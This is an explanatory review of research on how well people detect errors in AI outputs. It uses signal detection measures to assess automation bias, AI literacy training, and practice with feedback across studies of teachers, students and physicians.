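# Improving How Well People Detect Errors in AI Outputs: Training, Cognitive Aids and Cognitive Enhancement

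## How is error detection measured, and why do reviewers miss errors?

In human review of AI outputs, a person checks whether an output, such as a diagnosis, a grade, a block of code or a shortlist of job applicants, is right before anyone acts on it. Laws and ethical guidelines around the world call for such oversight in high-risk settings, as Langer, Baum and Schlicker note in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* (2024). This safeguard works only if the reviewer notices when the AI is wrong, and experiments show that reviewers miss many errors, some of them in plain view.

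People have proposed several ways to help reviewers detect errors. Employers can teach reviewers how AI systems fail or give them practice on known errors. Designers can change the procedure, for example by making reviewers answer before they see the machine's answer, or add information such as a confidence score to each output. Other proposals aim to change how the reviewer's brain works, using caffeine, prescription stimulants, dietary supplements or weak electrical currents through the scalp. Researchers have tried teaching and procedural changes on actual AI errors. The evidence for drugs and supplements comes mostly from tests of attention, memory or wakefulness, so applying it to AI review requires an argument that the effects carry over.

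Comparing training, cognitive aids and cognitive enhancement requires a common measure of success. The two most obvious measures, the number of errors caught and the percentage of correct verdicts, are both misleading.

### The four outcomes of a review

Each output is either right or wrong, and the reviewer either accepts it or flags it. Flagging a wrong output is a *hit*, and accepting one is a *miss*. Flagging a right output is a *false alarm*. Textbooks call accepting a right output a *correct rejection*, which is confusing here because the reviewer rejects the idea that there is an error, not the output. Researchers who study how people work with AI also call a miss *over-reliance* and a false alarm *under-reliance*.

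Two numbers summarise all four outcomes. The hit rate is the share of wrong outputs that the reviewer flags, and the false alarm rate is the share of right outputs that the reviewer flags. Subtracting each rate from 100% gives the share of wrong or right outputs that the reviewer doesn't flag. Computing either rate requires knowing which outputs are wrong, so experimenters often plant the errors themselves (*seeded errors*).

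The hit rate alone cannot measure skill, because a reviewer who flags everything catches every error. *Signal Detection Theory* (Wixted, 2026) illustrates this with a memory test in which someone studies 25 faces, then sees the same 25 again and says "yes, I saw that one" to each. The person may have an excellent memory, or may have severe amnesia and a habit of saying yes. The test could distinguish between these only if it also included new faces. Wixted calls testing people on only one kind of item a surprisingly common mistake, and some studies of AI review make it too, by showing reviewers only wrong outputs.

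The percentage of correct verdicts is flawed in a different way, because it can be high even when a reviewer catches no errors. If 10 outputs in 100 are wrong, a reviewer who accepts everything without reading it is right 90% of the time.

### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal detection theory, which took its modern form in statistics and the study of perception in the early 1950s, avoids both problems. It assumes that evidence is noisy. Suppose that every output gives the reviewer some impression of wrongness, weak or strong. Wrong outputs give a stronger impression on average, but there is overlap because some right answers look odd and some wrong ones look fine. The reviewer has to decide how strong the impression must be before flagging an output.

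How far apart the two sets lie is the reviewer's *sensitivity*, written d′ ("d-prime"). Where the reviewer draws the line is the *criterion*, written c. In the simplest version of the theory both sets of impressions follow bell curves of equal width, and both quantities come straight from the two rates:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false alarm rate)

c = −½ [z(hit rate) + z(false alarm rate)]

The function z converts a proportion into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve. A proportion of 0.5 becomes 0, 0.84 becomes about 1, and 0.16 becomes about −1. A d′ of zero means the reviewer cannot tell wrong outputs from right ones. A positive c means the reviewer is reluctant to flag outputs, and a negative c means the reviewer flags them readily.

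Wixted compares two people on the memory test. One has a hit rate of 0.84 and a false alarm rate of 0.16, and the other has 0.98 and 0.50. Both have a d′ of 2.0, meaning they separate old faces from new equally well. The first gets more answers correct, 84% against 74%, because the second is more willing to say yes (c of −1, against 0 for the first).

The same thing can happen when someone tries to improve AI review. In an invented example, 10 of 100 AI answers are wrong, and a reviewer flags 6 of the wrong answers and 9 of the 90 right ones. The hit rate is 0.60 and the false alarm rate is 0.10, so d′ is 0.25 − (−1.28), or about 1.5. Then the employer introduces an intervention such as a stern warning, and the reviewer flags 8 wrong answers and 23 right ones. For comparison, the last column of the table shows a reviewer who catches the two extra errors without raising more false alarms.

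| | Before | After the intervention | A gain in sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers flagged (of 10) | 6 | 8 | 8 |
| Right answers flagged (of 90) | 9 | 23 | 9 |
| Hit rate | 60% | 80% | 80% |
| False alarm rate | 10% | 26% | 10% |
| d′ | 1.53 | 1.50 | 2.12 |
| c | 0.51 | −0.09 | 0.22 |
| Share of flags that are correct | 40% | 26% | 47% |
| Verdicts correct overall | 87% | 75% | 89% |

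The intervention made the reviewer more suspicious but no better at telling wrong from right. Reporting only the hit rate would show a rise from 60% to 80% but leave out that the share of flags pointing to a real error fell from 40% to 26%. About three in four follow-up checks are now wasted.

Greater suspicion may still be worthwhile. The reviewer in the example catches two more errors but questions 14 more right answers, which is a net benefit if a missed error does more than seven times as much harm as a needless check. That could easily be true for drug doses but is unlikely for restaurant tips. The best criterion also depends on how accurate the machine is. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) models people who take advice from an AI system and concludes that a neutral stance works best when person and machine are about equally accurate, while leaning towards acceptance works better when the machine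 is more accurate. (In that model a negative c means readiness to accept the advice, the reverse of the convention here, so readers comparing studies need to check which one is in use.) Wixted notes that instructions and incentives move the criterion, so an employer who only wants reviewers to be more suspicious can ask them to be, and a training course or a pill ought to do more than that.

Langer and colleagues argue for using this framework to study human oversight of AI in general. They count unfair outputs as errors along with inaccurate ones, which means someone must choose a standard of fairness before hits and misses can be scored. They also ask which features of the task, the system and the person affect sensitivity, and which affect the readiness to report an error. *Same Performance, Hidden Bias* (2026) applies the idea to the design of AI assistance, where two designs can leave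 analysts equally accurate but with different thresholds for accepting evidence, so that they make different kinds of mistakes.

A reviewer's hit rate, the share of errors caught, doesn't measure how often the reviewer flags correct work. In *Beyond Accuracy*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) had five language models check another assistant's recommendations, some of which contained a planted error, and varied how elaborately the assistant described its own checking. The models caught at least 99% of the planted errors whatever the description, but their treatment of correct recommendations changed. As the descriptions became more detailed, the most susceptible model's false alarm rate, the share of correct recommendations it flagged as wrong, rose from 58% to 96%. People may respond differently, but the hit rate alone could miss the same kind of change in human reviewers.

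d′ cannot be calculated when a reviewer catches every error or raises no false alarms, because z is then infinite. The usual correction is to subtract half an item from a perfect score or add half an item to a score of zero, so 25 hits out of 25 count as 24.5, a rate of 0.98. Small samples are a worse problem. With ten wrong answers, as in the example above, each catch raises the hit rate by ten percentage points, and a rise from 6 to 8 catches could easily be luck. The formulas also assume bell curves of equal width, an assumption that real data often violate. Some researchers therefore prefer the "area under the curve", which is calculated from hit and false alarm rates at several settings of the criterion and does not assume bell curves.

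### Missing knowledge and saved effort

A low hit rate doesn't show why reviewers miss errors, and a remedy for one cause may do nothing for another. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (2026), a framework for organising human oversight, lists three requirements for successful monitoring: the relevant cues must be available, and the overseer must detect them and interpret them correctly. Detection can fail when the overseer lacks attention, motivation or training. When choosing a remedy, it helps to separate four causes of misses: reviewers lack knowledge, try to save effort, defer to the machine, or lose attention when errors are rare.

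The most obvious reason reviewers miss errors is that they lack the relevant knowledge. A reviewer who does not know contract law will not see that a contract summary gets the law wrong, however hard they look. Right and wrong outputs seem the same to them, so d′ is near zero. Language models make this worse because the cues people use to judge a human writer, such as fluent prose and orderly structure, also appear in wrong answers. Teaching might help, as might information the reviewer can check the answer against, but greater alertness would not.

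Reviewers also miss errors they could find, because accepting an answer is quicker than checking it. In *Plausibility as Failure* (Oliveira, Zagalo and colleagues, 2025), evaluators judged answers from several anonymised chatbots over three rounds. As the tasks became denser, the evaluators relied more on surface cues and accepted wrong but well-formed answers as credible. They also merged correctness, relevance and groundedness into one overall impression of the answer. The study can't show how much of this came from saving effort and how much from lacking the knowledge to spot errors, because both the tasks and the rating forms changed between rounds and there was no comparison group.

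Employers can make the problem worse by setting productivity targets that reward quick acceptance of AI outputs, according to *Keeping an Eye on AI*. Reviewers also correct fewer errors when each correction brings extra work. Giving reviewers more knowledge does not fix this, but changing the incentives or the amount of work a check takes might.

### Deference to the machine

A reviewer may also know the subject and read the output, yet still accept an error because a machine produced it. This tendency to accept a machine's output without giving enough attention to the evidence against it is called *automation bias*. It is hard to isolate, since a reviewer who accepts a wrong answer may not have known it was wrong.

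Goulas, Megalokonomou and Sotirakopoulos (2026), in *Why do experts miss AI’s errors?*, ruled out ignorance as an explanation for missed errors. They showed each of 1,339 working teachers across Greece a student's exercise in the teacher's own subject, a list marking each of the answer's five parts as correct or incorrect, and a proposed score of 5 out of 10. The proposed score was always wrong. In the harsh version, the student had four parts right and deserved an 8. In the lenient version, the student had one part right and deserved a 2. They randomly varied which version each teacher saw and whether the score appeared to come from a colleague or an algorithmic grading system. The teachers then gave their own grade, and the study measured how far it was from the deserved one.

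When the proposed score was too harsh, teachers' final grades were on average 1.39 points from the deserved grade if they thought a colleague had proposed the score, and 1.59 points away if they thought an AI had. After adjustment for the teachers' field, county and background, the difference was 0.30 points (95% confidence interval 0.10 to 0.50). The study's headline figure, a 22% greater distance from the deserved grade under the AI label, is based on this adjusted difference; the raw averages differ by about 14%.

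When the proposed score was too lenient, the label made no significant difference. The gap was 1.94 points under a colleague's name and 1.82 under the AI's. This does not show that the label has no effect on lenient scores, because the interval around the adjusted estimate runs from −0.63 to 0.41 and so includes an effect as large as the one found for harsh scores. However, when Goulas and colleagues analysed both versions together, they found a significant difference between the harsh and lenient versions.

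The error that both groups left uncorrected was larger than the effect of the label. The harsh score of 5 was three points from the deserved grade. Teachers who saw it left close to half of that error in place on average, whoever had supposedly made it, even with the marked answers in front of them. People seem to be drawn towards any proposed number, and automation bias added to this effect.

To explain why the AI label mattered only for harsh scores, Goulas and colleagues asked the teachers to rate the grader. They attribute about 73% of the effect to perceived ability and 47% to perceived responsibility (the shares overlap), and suggest that teachers see harshness as a sign of competence. This explanation is the weakest part of the study. The teachers gave their ratings after they had graded, and they rated the AI as less able than a human colleague even in the harsh version, which is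 hard to reconcile with an explanation based on greater perceived ability. The contrast between the teachers' opinions and their behaviour is better supported. Megalokonomou told Dolan (2026), in *Teachers say they distrust AI but still accept its harsh grading mistakes*, that distrust had not made the teachers more vigilant.

The label also had an effect among teachers under 51, those with postgraduate degrees, those in the humanities and those who called themselves good with technology, and its effect was close to zero in the opposite groups. If the technology result held up, it would be evidence against the idea that familiarity with technology protects reviewers. But the estimates for some of these groups overlap, and Goulas and colleagues advise caution.

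The experiment cannot provide a d′ because every score was wrong, which leaves no false alarm rate. For the same reason, it is unknown whether teachers would also have accepted a *correct* AI score more readily. Each teacher graded only one exercise.

Not all reviewers defer to AI. *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence* (Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues, 2026) found that professional radiologists gave AI predictions too little weight, and that seeing the predictions did not improve their performance on average. A warning against trusting AI, which might have helped the Greek teachers, would probably have made the radiologists perform worse.

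### Rare errors and fading attention

The remaining cause is *error prevalence*, the share of reviewed outputs that are wrong. People miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare, which psychologists call the *low-prevalence effect*. Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues first demonstrated it in visual search, where people look for a target such as a weapon in a picture of a suitcase. When they cut the share of pictures with a target from 50% to 1%, the share of targets missed rose from 7% to 30%, as *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* recounts. Later studies found the effect in searches of mammograms, skin lesions and road scenes. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies in which radiologists and airport screeners showed the effect despite their training.

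Much of the low-prevalence effect is a change of criterion. As targets become rarer, people demand more evidence before they report one, so misses go up and false alarms usually go down, while sensitivity changes little. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a consistent finding of the field. Searchers also give up sooner on each picture when targets are rare.

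A reviewer who wants to make as few mistakes of any kind as possible will miss a larger share of errors when errors are rare. For a reviewer with a d′ of 2, if half the outputs are wrong, the best policy is a neutral criterion, which catches 84% of the errors. If only one output in ten is wrong, the best criterion in theory is about 1.1, which catches only 46%. Compared with the neutral criterion, this cuts false alarms from 16% to under 2% of correct outputs, and because most outputs are correct, total mistakes fall from 16 to about 7 per 100 outputs. But the reviewer is then a poor safeguard, because more than half the errors get through.

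Caruso and colleagues review experiments in which telling people after every trial whether they were right made the effect stronger, presumably because most of the feedback confirmed that there had been nothing to find. Without feedback, the effect often shrank. In some sorting tasks it even reversed, and people began to see the rare category in borderline cases. Wolfe's group tried several remedies, including having people search in pairs and forcing them to slow down. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, the only remedy that raised detection was bursts of frequent targets with feedback, which also raised false alarms.

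People may miss rare targets mainly because their minds wander, rather than because their criterion shifts. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned people to search for a letter T among Ls when the T appeared on either 10% or 50% of 1,420 trials. After a quarter of the trials, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else. The final analysis covered 60 people. As expected, the rare-target group missed a larger share of targets, but most of the difference could be attributed to mind wandering in the majority of the analyses. Mind wandering was self-reported and can't be randomly assigned, so the causal claim is less secure than the design suggests. If the claim is right, it would call for breaks, variety or perhaps a stimulant, rather than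 the change in expectations that would correct a shifted criterion.

Detection also worsens with time on task, as *vigilance*, the ability to sustain attention to rare signals over a long period, declines. *Vigilance Decrement and Enhancement Techniques* (Al-Shargie, Tariq and colleagues, 2019) cites a study in which detection fell by 15% within 30 minutes of monotonous work. Researchers disagree about whether this happens because watching is hard work that uses up mental resources (overload theories) or because it offers too little stimulation, so attention drifts (underload theories).

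None of these search and vigilance experiments had people review AI outputs. As *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* notes, classic vigilance tasks use brief signals that vanish if nobody catches them, while a medical image stays in view until the reader moves on. An AI answer also stays in view, so visual search is the closer comparison. But finding a false statement in a paragraph also requires understanding the text, and it is unclear how far the numbers apply. The low-prevalence effect is still a reasonable concern, because AI systems used at work are usually right, far more often than in most experiments. If the effect holds for their outputs, each improvement in a system would make reviewers more likely to miss the errors that remain.

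### How trials test a remedy

Researchers can test whether a remedy works by running a *randomised trial*, in which they assign people by chance to get either the remedy or a comparison. The comparison may be a different treatment, a dummy pill or nothing. With enough people, the groups differ only in what the experimenter gave them, so a difference in results must come from that. The Greek grading experiment was a randomised trial in which the treatment was the label on the score.

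In a *crossover trial*, each participant takes every treatment, in random order, on different days. The order has to be random because participants improve with practice from one day to the next. Comparing each person with themselves removes the large differences between individuals, so the trial needs fewer people. Crossover trials work well for drugs such as caffeine, whose effects wear off, but poorly for teaching, because participants can't unlearn a lesson before the next session.

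Trials often measure performance on a task other than the one that matters. *Transfer* occurs when a gain on the trained or tested task carries over to another. It is called near transfer if the tasks are alike and far transfer if they are not. Al-Shargie and colleagues cite vigilance experiments in which people who received feedback on their results improved, and some of the improvement carried over to a similar task, which is near transfer. Anyone who claims that a stimulant will help programmers find bugs in AI-written code because it helped volunteers watch for a flicker on a screen is assuming far transfer, and also that the programmers miss bugs because their attention fades. If they miss bugs because they don't know the programming library, the stimulant will make them more alert but still unable to judge the code.

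## Does teaching people how AI fails make them better at catching its errors?

AI literacy training teaches people how AI systems work, where they go wrong and how to check their output. It targets reviewers who miss errors because they lack knowledge, but it teaches them about AI rather than about the subject they are reviewing, such as contract law.

Few experiments have measured whether training people on how AI fails helps them reject wrong answers, and most have been small. Short lessons seem to make people question AI more often, but the evidence that they help people tell wrong answers from right ones is much weaker.

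The European Union's AI Act, as adopted in 2024, requires organisations that use high-risk AI systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. It also requires suppliers to provide those systems in a way that lets overseers stay aware of automation bias. But awareness may not be enough, since the Greek teachers in the grading experiment said they distrusted AI and still deferred to its harsh marks.

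### What the training contains

*Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) argues for teaching users what AI systems can and cannot do. Many users don't realise how a language model's output can be flawed. For example, a model's explanation of its answer may be inconsistent, or may not reflect how it reached that answer. Published test scores are little help, because few people know what 85% on MMLU, a standard exam for language models, means for their own work. The paper suggests plain summaries of how a model is likely to perform, to help people predict where it will fail.

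Puppart and Aru (2025), in *Short-term AI literacy intervention does not reduce over-reliance on incorrect ChatGPT recommendations*, tested a short written lesson on Estonian school students. The lesson explains that ChatGPT works by predicting the next word, and gives advice on writing clear requests. It then uses screenshots of real mistakes to show that ChatGPT can fail at simple maths and logic, misjudge real-world situations, invent facts and references, and repeat social biases. It also explains that people overlook these mistakes because ChatGPT sounds confident even when it is wrong, and because it can explain quantum physics correctly and then fail at an easy puzzle. It ends with tips, such as asking the same question several times, asking for the reasoning and checking facts elsewhere.

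A lesson like this raises reviewers' sensitivity only if it gives them a way to tell wrong outputs from right ones. Telling students that ChatGPT makes mistakes in maths gives them a reason to doubt all its maths answers equally, which shifts their criterion. Advising them to check whether an answer meets every condition in the question is more useful, because wrong answers will fail that check more often than right ones.

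### More suspicion, but not better judgement

Puppart and Aru randomly assigned students in their final year of school to read either the whole lesson or, as a control, only its opening, a general description of ChatGPT and its strengths. The analysis covered 36 students, 19 in the full-lesson group and 17 in the control group. On average, the full-lesson group read for 4.3 minutes and the control group for 0.9 minutes.

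All the students then worked on eight maths puzzles from a competition for seventh- and eighth-graders. Each puzzle came with a screenshot of a real answer from ChatGPT (GPT-4o). Four of these answers were right and four were wrong. Students could either use ChatGPT's answer or choose from four other options, so a student who rejected a right answer could no longer solve the puzzle.

Overall, students accepted 52.1% of the wrong answers. Those who had read the lesson accepted 48.7% and the control group accepted 55.9%, a difference that could easily be due to chance. The lesson had a clearer effect on how students treated right answers. Those who had read it rejected 36.8% of them, compared with 19.1% in the control group (p = .025, meaning that a difference at least this large would occur about one time in 40 if the lesson had no effect).

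Puppart and Aru don't calculate d′, but entering their group averages into the standard formulas gives the sensitivity and criterion in this table.

| | Full lesson | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers rejected (hit rate) | 51.3% | 44.1% |
| Right answers rejected (false alarm rate) | 36.8% | 19.1% |
| d′ | 0.37 | 0.73 |
| c | 0.15 | 0.51 |
| Decisions correct overall | 57.2% | 62.5% |

On these figures, the lesson made students more likely to reject ChatGPT's answers, whether the answers were right or wrong. Students were no better at telling right answers from wrong ones, and may have been worse. The apparent fall in d′ is weak evidence of harm, because with so few students and only four puzzles of each kind, a gap this size could well be due to chance. A d′ calculated from group averages also only approximates a typical student's d′.

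The trial was also too small to show that the lesson failed to reduce over-reliance. The averages and the spread around them imply a 95% confidence interval that runs from a reduction of about 27 percentage points to an increase of about 13. (The published p-value of .236 matches a one-sided test. The usual two-sided test gives about .47.)

The lesson may simply have put students off ChatGPT. Puppart and Aru doubt this because a general aversion should also have reduced over-reliance. But over-reliance was seven points lower in the lesson group, and the interval includes a much larger fall, so a general aversion fits the data better than they suggest.

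Students who took longer to decide on wrong answers accepted fewer of them (a rank correlation of −0.41), but students who took longer on right answers also rejected more of them (0.35). Puppart and Aru link over-reliance to fast thinking, but slower students may just have been more suspicious of everything. The lesson made no significant difference to how long students took.

Puppart and Aru excluded five students who had spent less than 30 seconds reading the full lesson, but they describe no similar exclusion from the control group. This probably biased the comparison in the lesson's favour, because students who rush their reading may also check answers less carefully, and removing them from only the lesson group would leave it with a larger share of careful students.

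Two things may explain why the lesson didn't help more. Students were looking at a screenshot, so they couldn't use much of the lesson's advice, such as asking ChatGPT again or requesting further reasoning. They also had to work through the maths to find the errors, which the lesson didn't teach them to do.

The students' own answers suggest that many of them could not do the maths or did not try. They rejected wrong answers 69 times in total, but then chose the right answer only 22 times (32%), not far above the 25% expected from guessing among the four options. In a puzzle about a faulty scale, 19 of the 36 students accepted ChatGPT's answer even though its solution gave one of the objects a weight of −200 grams.

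### Why earlier studies found a benefit

Puppart and Aru summarise two earlier experiments in which a short text did reduce over-reliance. Chiang and Yin (2021) warned people that an AI system's performance drops on unfamiliar data. Morrill and Noetel (2023) gave people a five-minute AI literacy text, after which both over-reliance and under-reliance fell, which suggests that people's judgement improved and that they didn't just become more suspicious.

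These findings may not conflict with the Estonian one, since that trial could have missed a sizeable benefit. The difference may also come from what people were told. Chiang and Yin told people *when* the system would be less reliable, so anyone who could recognise unfamiliar data had a reason to doubt some of the advice more than the rest. The Estonian lesson's warning about maths and logic applied equally to all eight puzzles. Another explanation, from Puppart and Aru, is that earlier experiments used simulated AI systems, which people may not trust in the same way they trust a chatbot.

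Puppart and Aru also cite research comparing people who already differ in their knowledge of AI. Jacobs and colleagues (2021) found that clinicians who called themselves "not at all familiar" with machine learning were seven times as likely to choose a treatment that matched the AI's recommendation as those who were "extremely familiar" with it. This is weaker evidence for training than an experiment would provide, because the two groups may have differed in other ways, such as clinical experience. Also, following a recommendation is a mistake only when the recommendation is wrong. There was no sign in the Greek grading experiment that familiarity with technology protects reviewers.

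### Teaching that includes practice

*Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (Clerc, Abdelghani and colleagues, 2026) reports more encouraging results from a two-hour workshop at a French middle school. Pupils learned how language models generate text and why they should not accept fluent answers uncritically. They discussed common problems in AI outputs as a class, then practised in small groups. Each group received a goal and a draft prompt, and predicted whether the prompt would get a satisfactory answer. They then tried it on a chatbot, judged the answer, and revised the prompt or continued the conversation if needed.

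Two days later, the pupils had 90 minutes to solve six science problems with a chatbot's help. The workshop had not covered these problems. Each problem came with a suggested prompt, which pupils could use or replace with their own. Three of the prompts omitted important information and were likely to produce generic or incomplete answers, but nobody told the pupils this. A control group that had not attended the workshop solved the same problems. The analysis covered 116 pupils, 76 from the workshop and 40 controls.

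| | Workshop | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Vague prompts accepted | 51.5% | 66.7% |
| Good prompts accepted | 74.4% | 79.2% |
| Follow-up question asked after accepting a vague prompt | 59.2% | 27.9% |
| d′ for telling vague prompts from good ones | 0.53 | 0.28 |
| Average final score (out of 20) | 11.4 | 10.3 |

It is not clear that the workshop made pupils more discerning. Workshop pupils accepted fewer vague prompts than the control group, with no significant difference for good prompts. This looks better than the Estonian result, where the extra suspicion was mainly directed at right answers. But neither the difference in d′ (p = .150) nor the direct test of whether the workshop affected vague prompts more than good ones (p = .228) was significant.

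The workshop had a much larger effect on follow-up questions. After accepting a vague prompt, workshop pupils were about twice as likely as controls to ask the chatbot a follow-up question. Clerc and colleagues suggest that the workshop helped pupils act on their doubts more than it helped them notice problems. They point out that pupils who were better at telling vague prompts from good ones also got higher final scores, and that this link was reliable only in the workshop group. But the strength of the link did not differ significantly between the groups (p = .072).

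Another result supports the idea that pupils need to know what to do with their doubts. Pupils in the control group who replaced a good prompt with their own scored about 4.3 points lower than when they accepted one, whereas workshop pupils who did the same scored 1.6 points higher. Rejecting sound AI output can lead to worse results when people have nothing better to replace it with.

These measures mostly concern the prompt, while a reviewer has to judge the answer. But Clerc and colleagues also asked pupils whether they thought the chatbot's answers were correct. Both groups rightly judged answers to good prompts more favourably than answers to vague ones, but the workshop group distinguished between them more sharply. Its odds ratio for this distinction was about 2.5 times as large as the control group's (p = .012). Clerc and colleagues conclude that the workshop made pupils' judgements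 more accurate.

This is the best evidence in the study that teaching helps people evaluate AI answers, but it is indirect. Clerc and colleagues did not collect the conversations, to protect the pupils' privacy, so they used the type of prompt as a stand-in for the quality of the answer, after confirming separately that the vague prompts tended to produce poor answers. Overly general answers are also easier to recognise than specific, confident falsehoods. Finally, the workshop had already changed which suggested prompts pupils accepted, and the analysis included only the problems on which they accepted one, so the groups were not judging quite the same set of answers.

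The two groups may also have differed from the start, because the school timetable determined which classes attended the workshop. The study had no measure of science ability that could rule this out. Of the 162 pupils who began, 27 attended the workshop but missed the test, and another 19 did not finish all six problems. Only the workshop group could lose pupils between sessions, because the control group had a single session. If the absent pupils were less diligent than their classmates, their absence made the workshop look more effective than it was.

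In the workshop, pupils rehearsed the same steps that the test measured, but with different subject matter. The improvement is therefore near transfer, and some or all of it may have come from this practice rather than from learning how language models fail. It is also unknown whether the new habits lasted longer than two days.

### Physicians with 20 hours of training

Professionals with much longer training still perform worse when the AI's advice contains errors. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a trial in which 44 physicians in Pakistan diagnosed six written cases in 75 minutes. All had completed a 20-hour course on what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically. They could consult ChatGPT's recommendations as well as the usual medical resources.

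The trial randomly assigned half of the physicians to receive recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases. The trial's protocol, *Trust or Verify?*, describes these as subtle but clinically significant errors that trained doctors should be able to identify. About 70% of the physicians in both groups consulted ChatGPT, according to a summary in NEJM Clinician.

Three other physicians scored the diagnoses and the reasoning behind them without knowing who had received the flawed advice. Physicians with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice averaged 73.3%. The adjusted difference was 14.0 percentage points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). Accuracy on the leading diagnosis was 90.5% with error-free advice and 76.1% with flawed advice. Since the flawed advice contained errors in only half of the cases, the drop on those cases was probably about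 twice the average drop.

The trial does not show whether the course helped, because every physician had taken it. Without the course, they might have done much worse or just the same.

The difference in scores is also an imperfect measure of automation bias. Physicians in the error-free group had sound advice for all six cases, while those in the other group had it for only three. A physician who spotted every planted error would still have had to diagnose three cases without the AI's help, and would probably have scored lower than a colleague who was shown the right answer. Some physicians probably adopted the planted errors, but we can't tell from the scores how many. A third group working without AI would have helped to distinguish the harm caused by wrong advice from the effect of losing correct advice.

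Other medical studies leave the same gap. *The impact of large language models on diagnostic reasoning among LLM-trained physicians*, a randomised trial with 60 participants, also enrolled only physicians who had received AI training. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) tested an additional safeguard on trained physicians rather than the training itself.

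*Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* (2026) describes a pilot exercise in which second-year medical students attended a lecture on what AI can and cannot do, then worked on diagnosis with a chatbot. The students did not appear to reliably tell helpful AI influence from harmful influence. The lecture was part of the exercise, so we don't know how they would have done without it, but the result suggests that a single lecture is not enough for people who are still learning medicine. Like the Estonian students with their maths puzzles, they may have lacked the subject knowledge needed to find the errors.

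### Literacy scores and actual behaviour

AI literacy training can raise people's questionnaire scores without improving how they handle wrong answers. This matters because a questionnaire is the easiest way for an employer or school to check whether training has worked. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) tested training in which people play the role of a language model. The trained group scored higher than the control group on a scale of AI literacy (55.2 against 51.4), with a particularly large difference in data literacy. The groups did not differ significantly on items about detecting AI or recognising its attempts to persuade. The study was about persuasion, so it does not show whether the training helped anyone find errors.

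Self-reports have not matched behaviour well where researchers have measured both. Clerc and colleagues asked pupils how familiar they were with ChatGPT, how much they trusted it and how useful they found it. Their answers were essentially uncorrelated with final scores (r = 0.01) and did not reliably predict whether they rejected vague prompts or asked follow-up questions. A general questionnaire about how pupils monitor their own thinking was no more predictive.

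In the Estonian trial, students who had read the full lesson felt better informed than the control group about how ChatGPT works and how to use it wisely, but not significantly better informed about its limitations, which the lesson covered at length. Puppart and Aru suggest that the students may already have known about these limitations. If so, the students accepted about half of the wrong answers despite knowing that ChatGPT makes mistakes, and telling them again would not have addressed the cause.

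The lesson did not make students noticeably less sure of themselves either. After each puzzle, students rated from 1 to 5 how much they agreed that their answer was correct. The average was 3.58 with the lesson and 3.67 without it, so both groups leaned towards believing they were right, though only 43% of all final answers were correct.

Changing how people think of AI does not have a simple effect on how much they rely on it. In *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025), researchers randomly assigned 470 people to watch a short video presenting language models as machines, tools or companions, or no video. The companion group was more inclined than the others to believe that the models had mental capacities such as intentions and memory. A second study with 604 people replicated this result, but the paper describes the videos'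 effects on reliance as "nuanced".

Employers would learn more from a test that uses the task reviewers will actually do. They could give staff a mix of right and wrong AI outputs, with some staff taking the course before the test and others after it, and count how many outputs of each kind each group rejects.

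## Does practice on known errors, with feedback, help?

In practice with feedback, people judge an AI output and then learn whether they were right, so they deal with particular mistakes instead of just being told that the system makes them. The French workshop included some of this, because pupils predicted how a prompt would turn out and then tried it.

In experiments with a simulated control system, people who had seen fault-diagnosis software fail checked its later work more thoroughly than people who had only been told that it could fail. In the larger of the two experiments, they were also less likely to follow wrong advice. But the improvement seems to be specific to the kind of failure they had seen, and the software had a far narrower job than a language model does.

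### What practice could change

Practice may teach reviewers what errors look like. An editor who has corrected dozens of made-up references in chatbot answers may start to notice features they share, such as a title that matches the question too closely. This raises sensitivity if future errors have the same features.

Practice may also teach reviewers where a system is unreliable, which helps even if they can't judge any individual output on its merits. In a hypothetical example, an AI system gets one of 50 questions about national law wrong and nine of 50 about local law. A reviewer who knows no law but flags every answer about local law catches nine of the ten errors and wrongly flags 41 of the 90 right answers, for a d′ of about 1.4. A general warning that the system makes mistakes in law would leave the same reviewer's d′ at zero.

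Finally, practice may make reviewers more likely to flag any output, correct or not. Someone who has just seen many errors expects more of them and needs less evidence to report one. This shifts the criterion but leaves sensitivity unchanged.

### Meeting failures compared with hearing about them

In *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control* (Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey, 2008), 24 engineering students supervised a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised an alarm when something broke, identified the fault and proposed a repair. The students had already spent a four-hour session learning to find and manage faults by hand. They could call up tank levels, flow rates and graphs to check the aid's output.

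All the students were told that the aid could fail and that they should cross-check it. For half of them, the aid then worked perfectly throughout training. For the other half, it missed two of the ten faults, and the experimenter told students after each 20-minute unit how well they had detected faults. In the test that followed, the aid handled nine faults correctly, missed the tenth and thirteenth, and misdiagnosed the fourteenth.

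| | Warning only | Warning and missed alarms in training |
|---|---|---|
| Look-ups per minute while no alarm was showing | 14.4 | 19.1 |
| Overlooked the first fault that the aid missed | 80% | 18% |
| Overlooked the second fault that the aid missed | 22% | 18% |
| Followed the wrong diagnosis | about 74% | about 74% |

Students who had already experienced missed alarms were much better at noticing the first one in the test. The groups were tiny (the percentages fit eight students out of ten and two out of eleven), but a gap that large is unlikely to be due to chance (p < .01). The other group had caught up by the second missed alarm, presumably because they had learned the same lesson from the first.

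The training did not protect students from the wrong diagnosis. By then, however, both groups had experienced missed alarms, so this comparison does not isolate the effect of the training. The first nine faults, before the aid had failed in the test, provide better evidence. Students looked up about 60% of the information they needed to verify each diagnosis, with no difference between the groups. Seeing the aid miss faults in training led students to watch for missed faults, but not to doubt its diagnoses.

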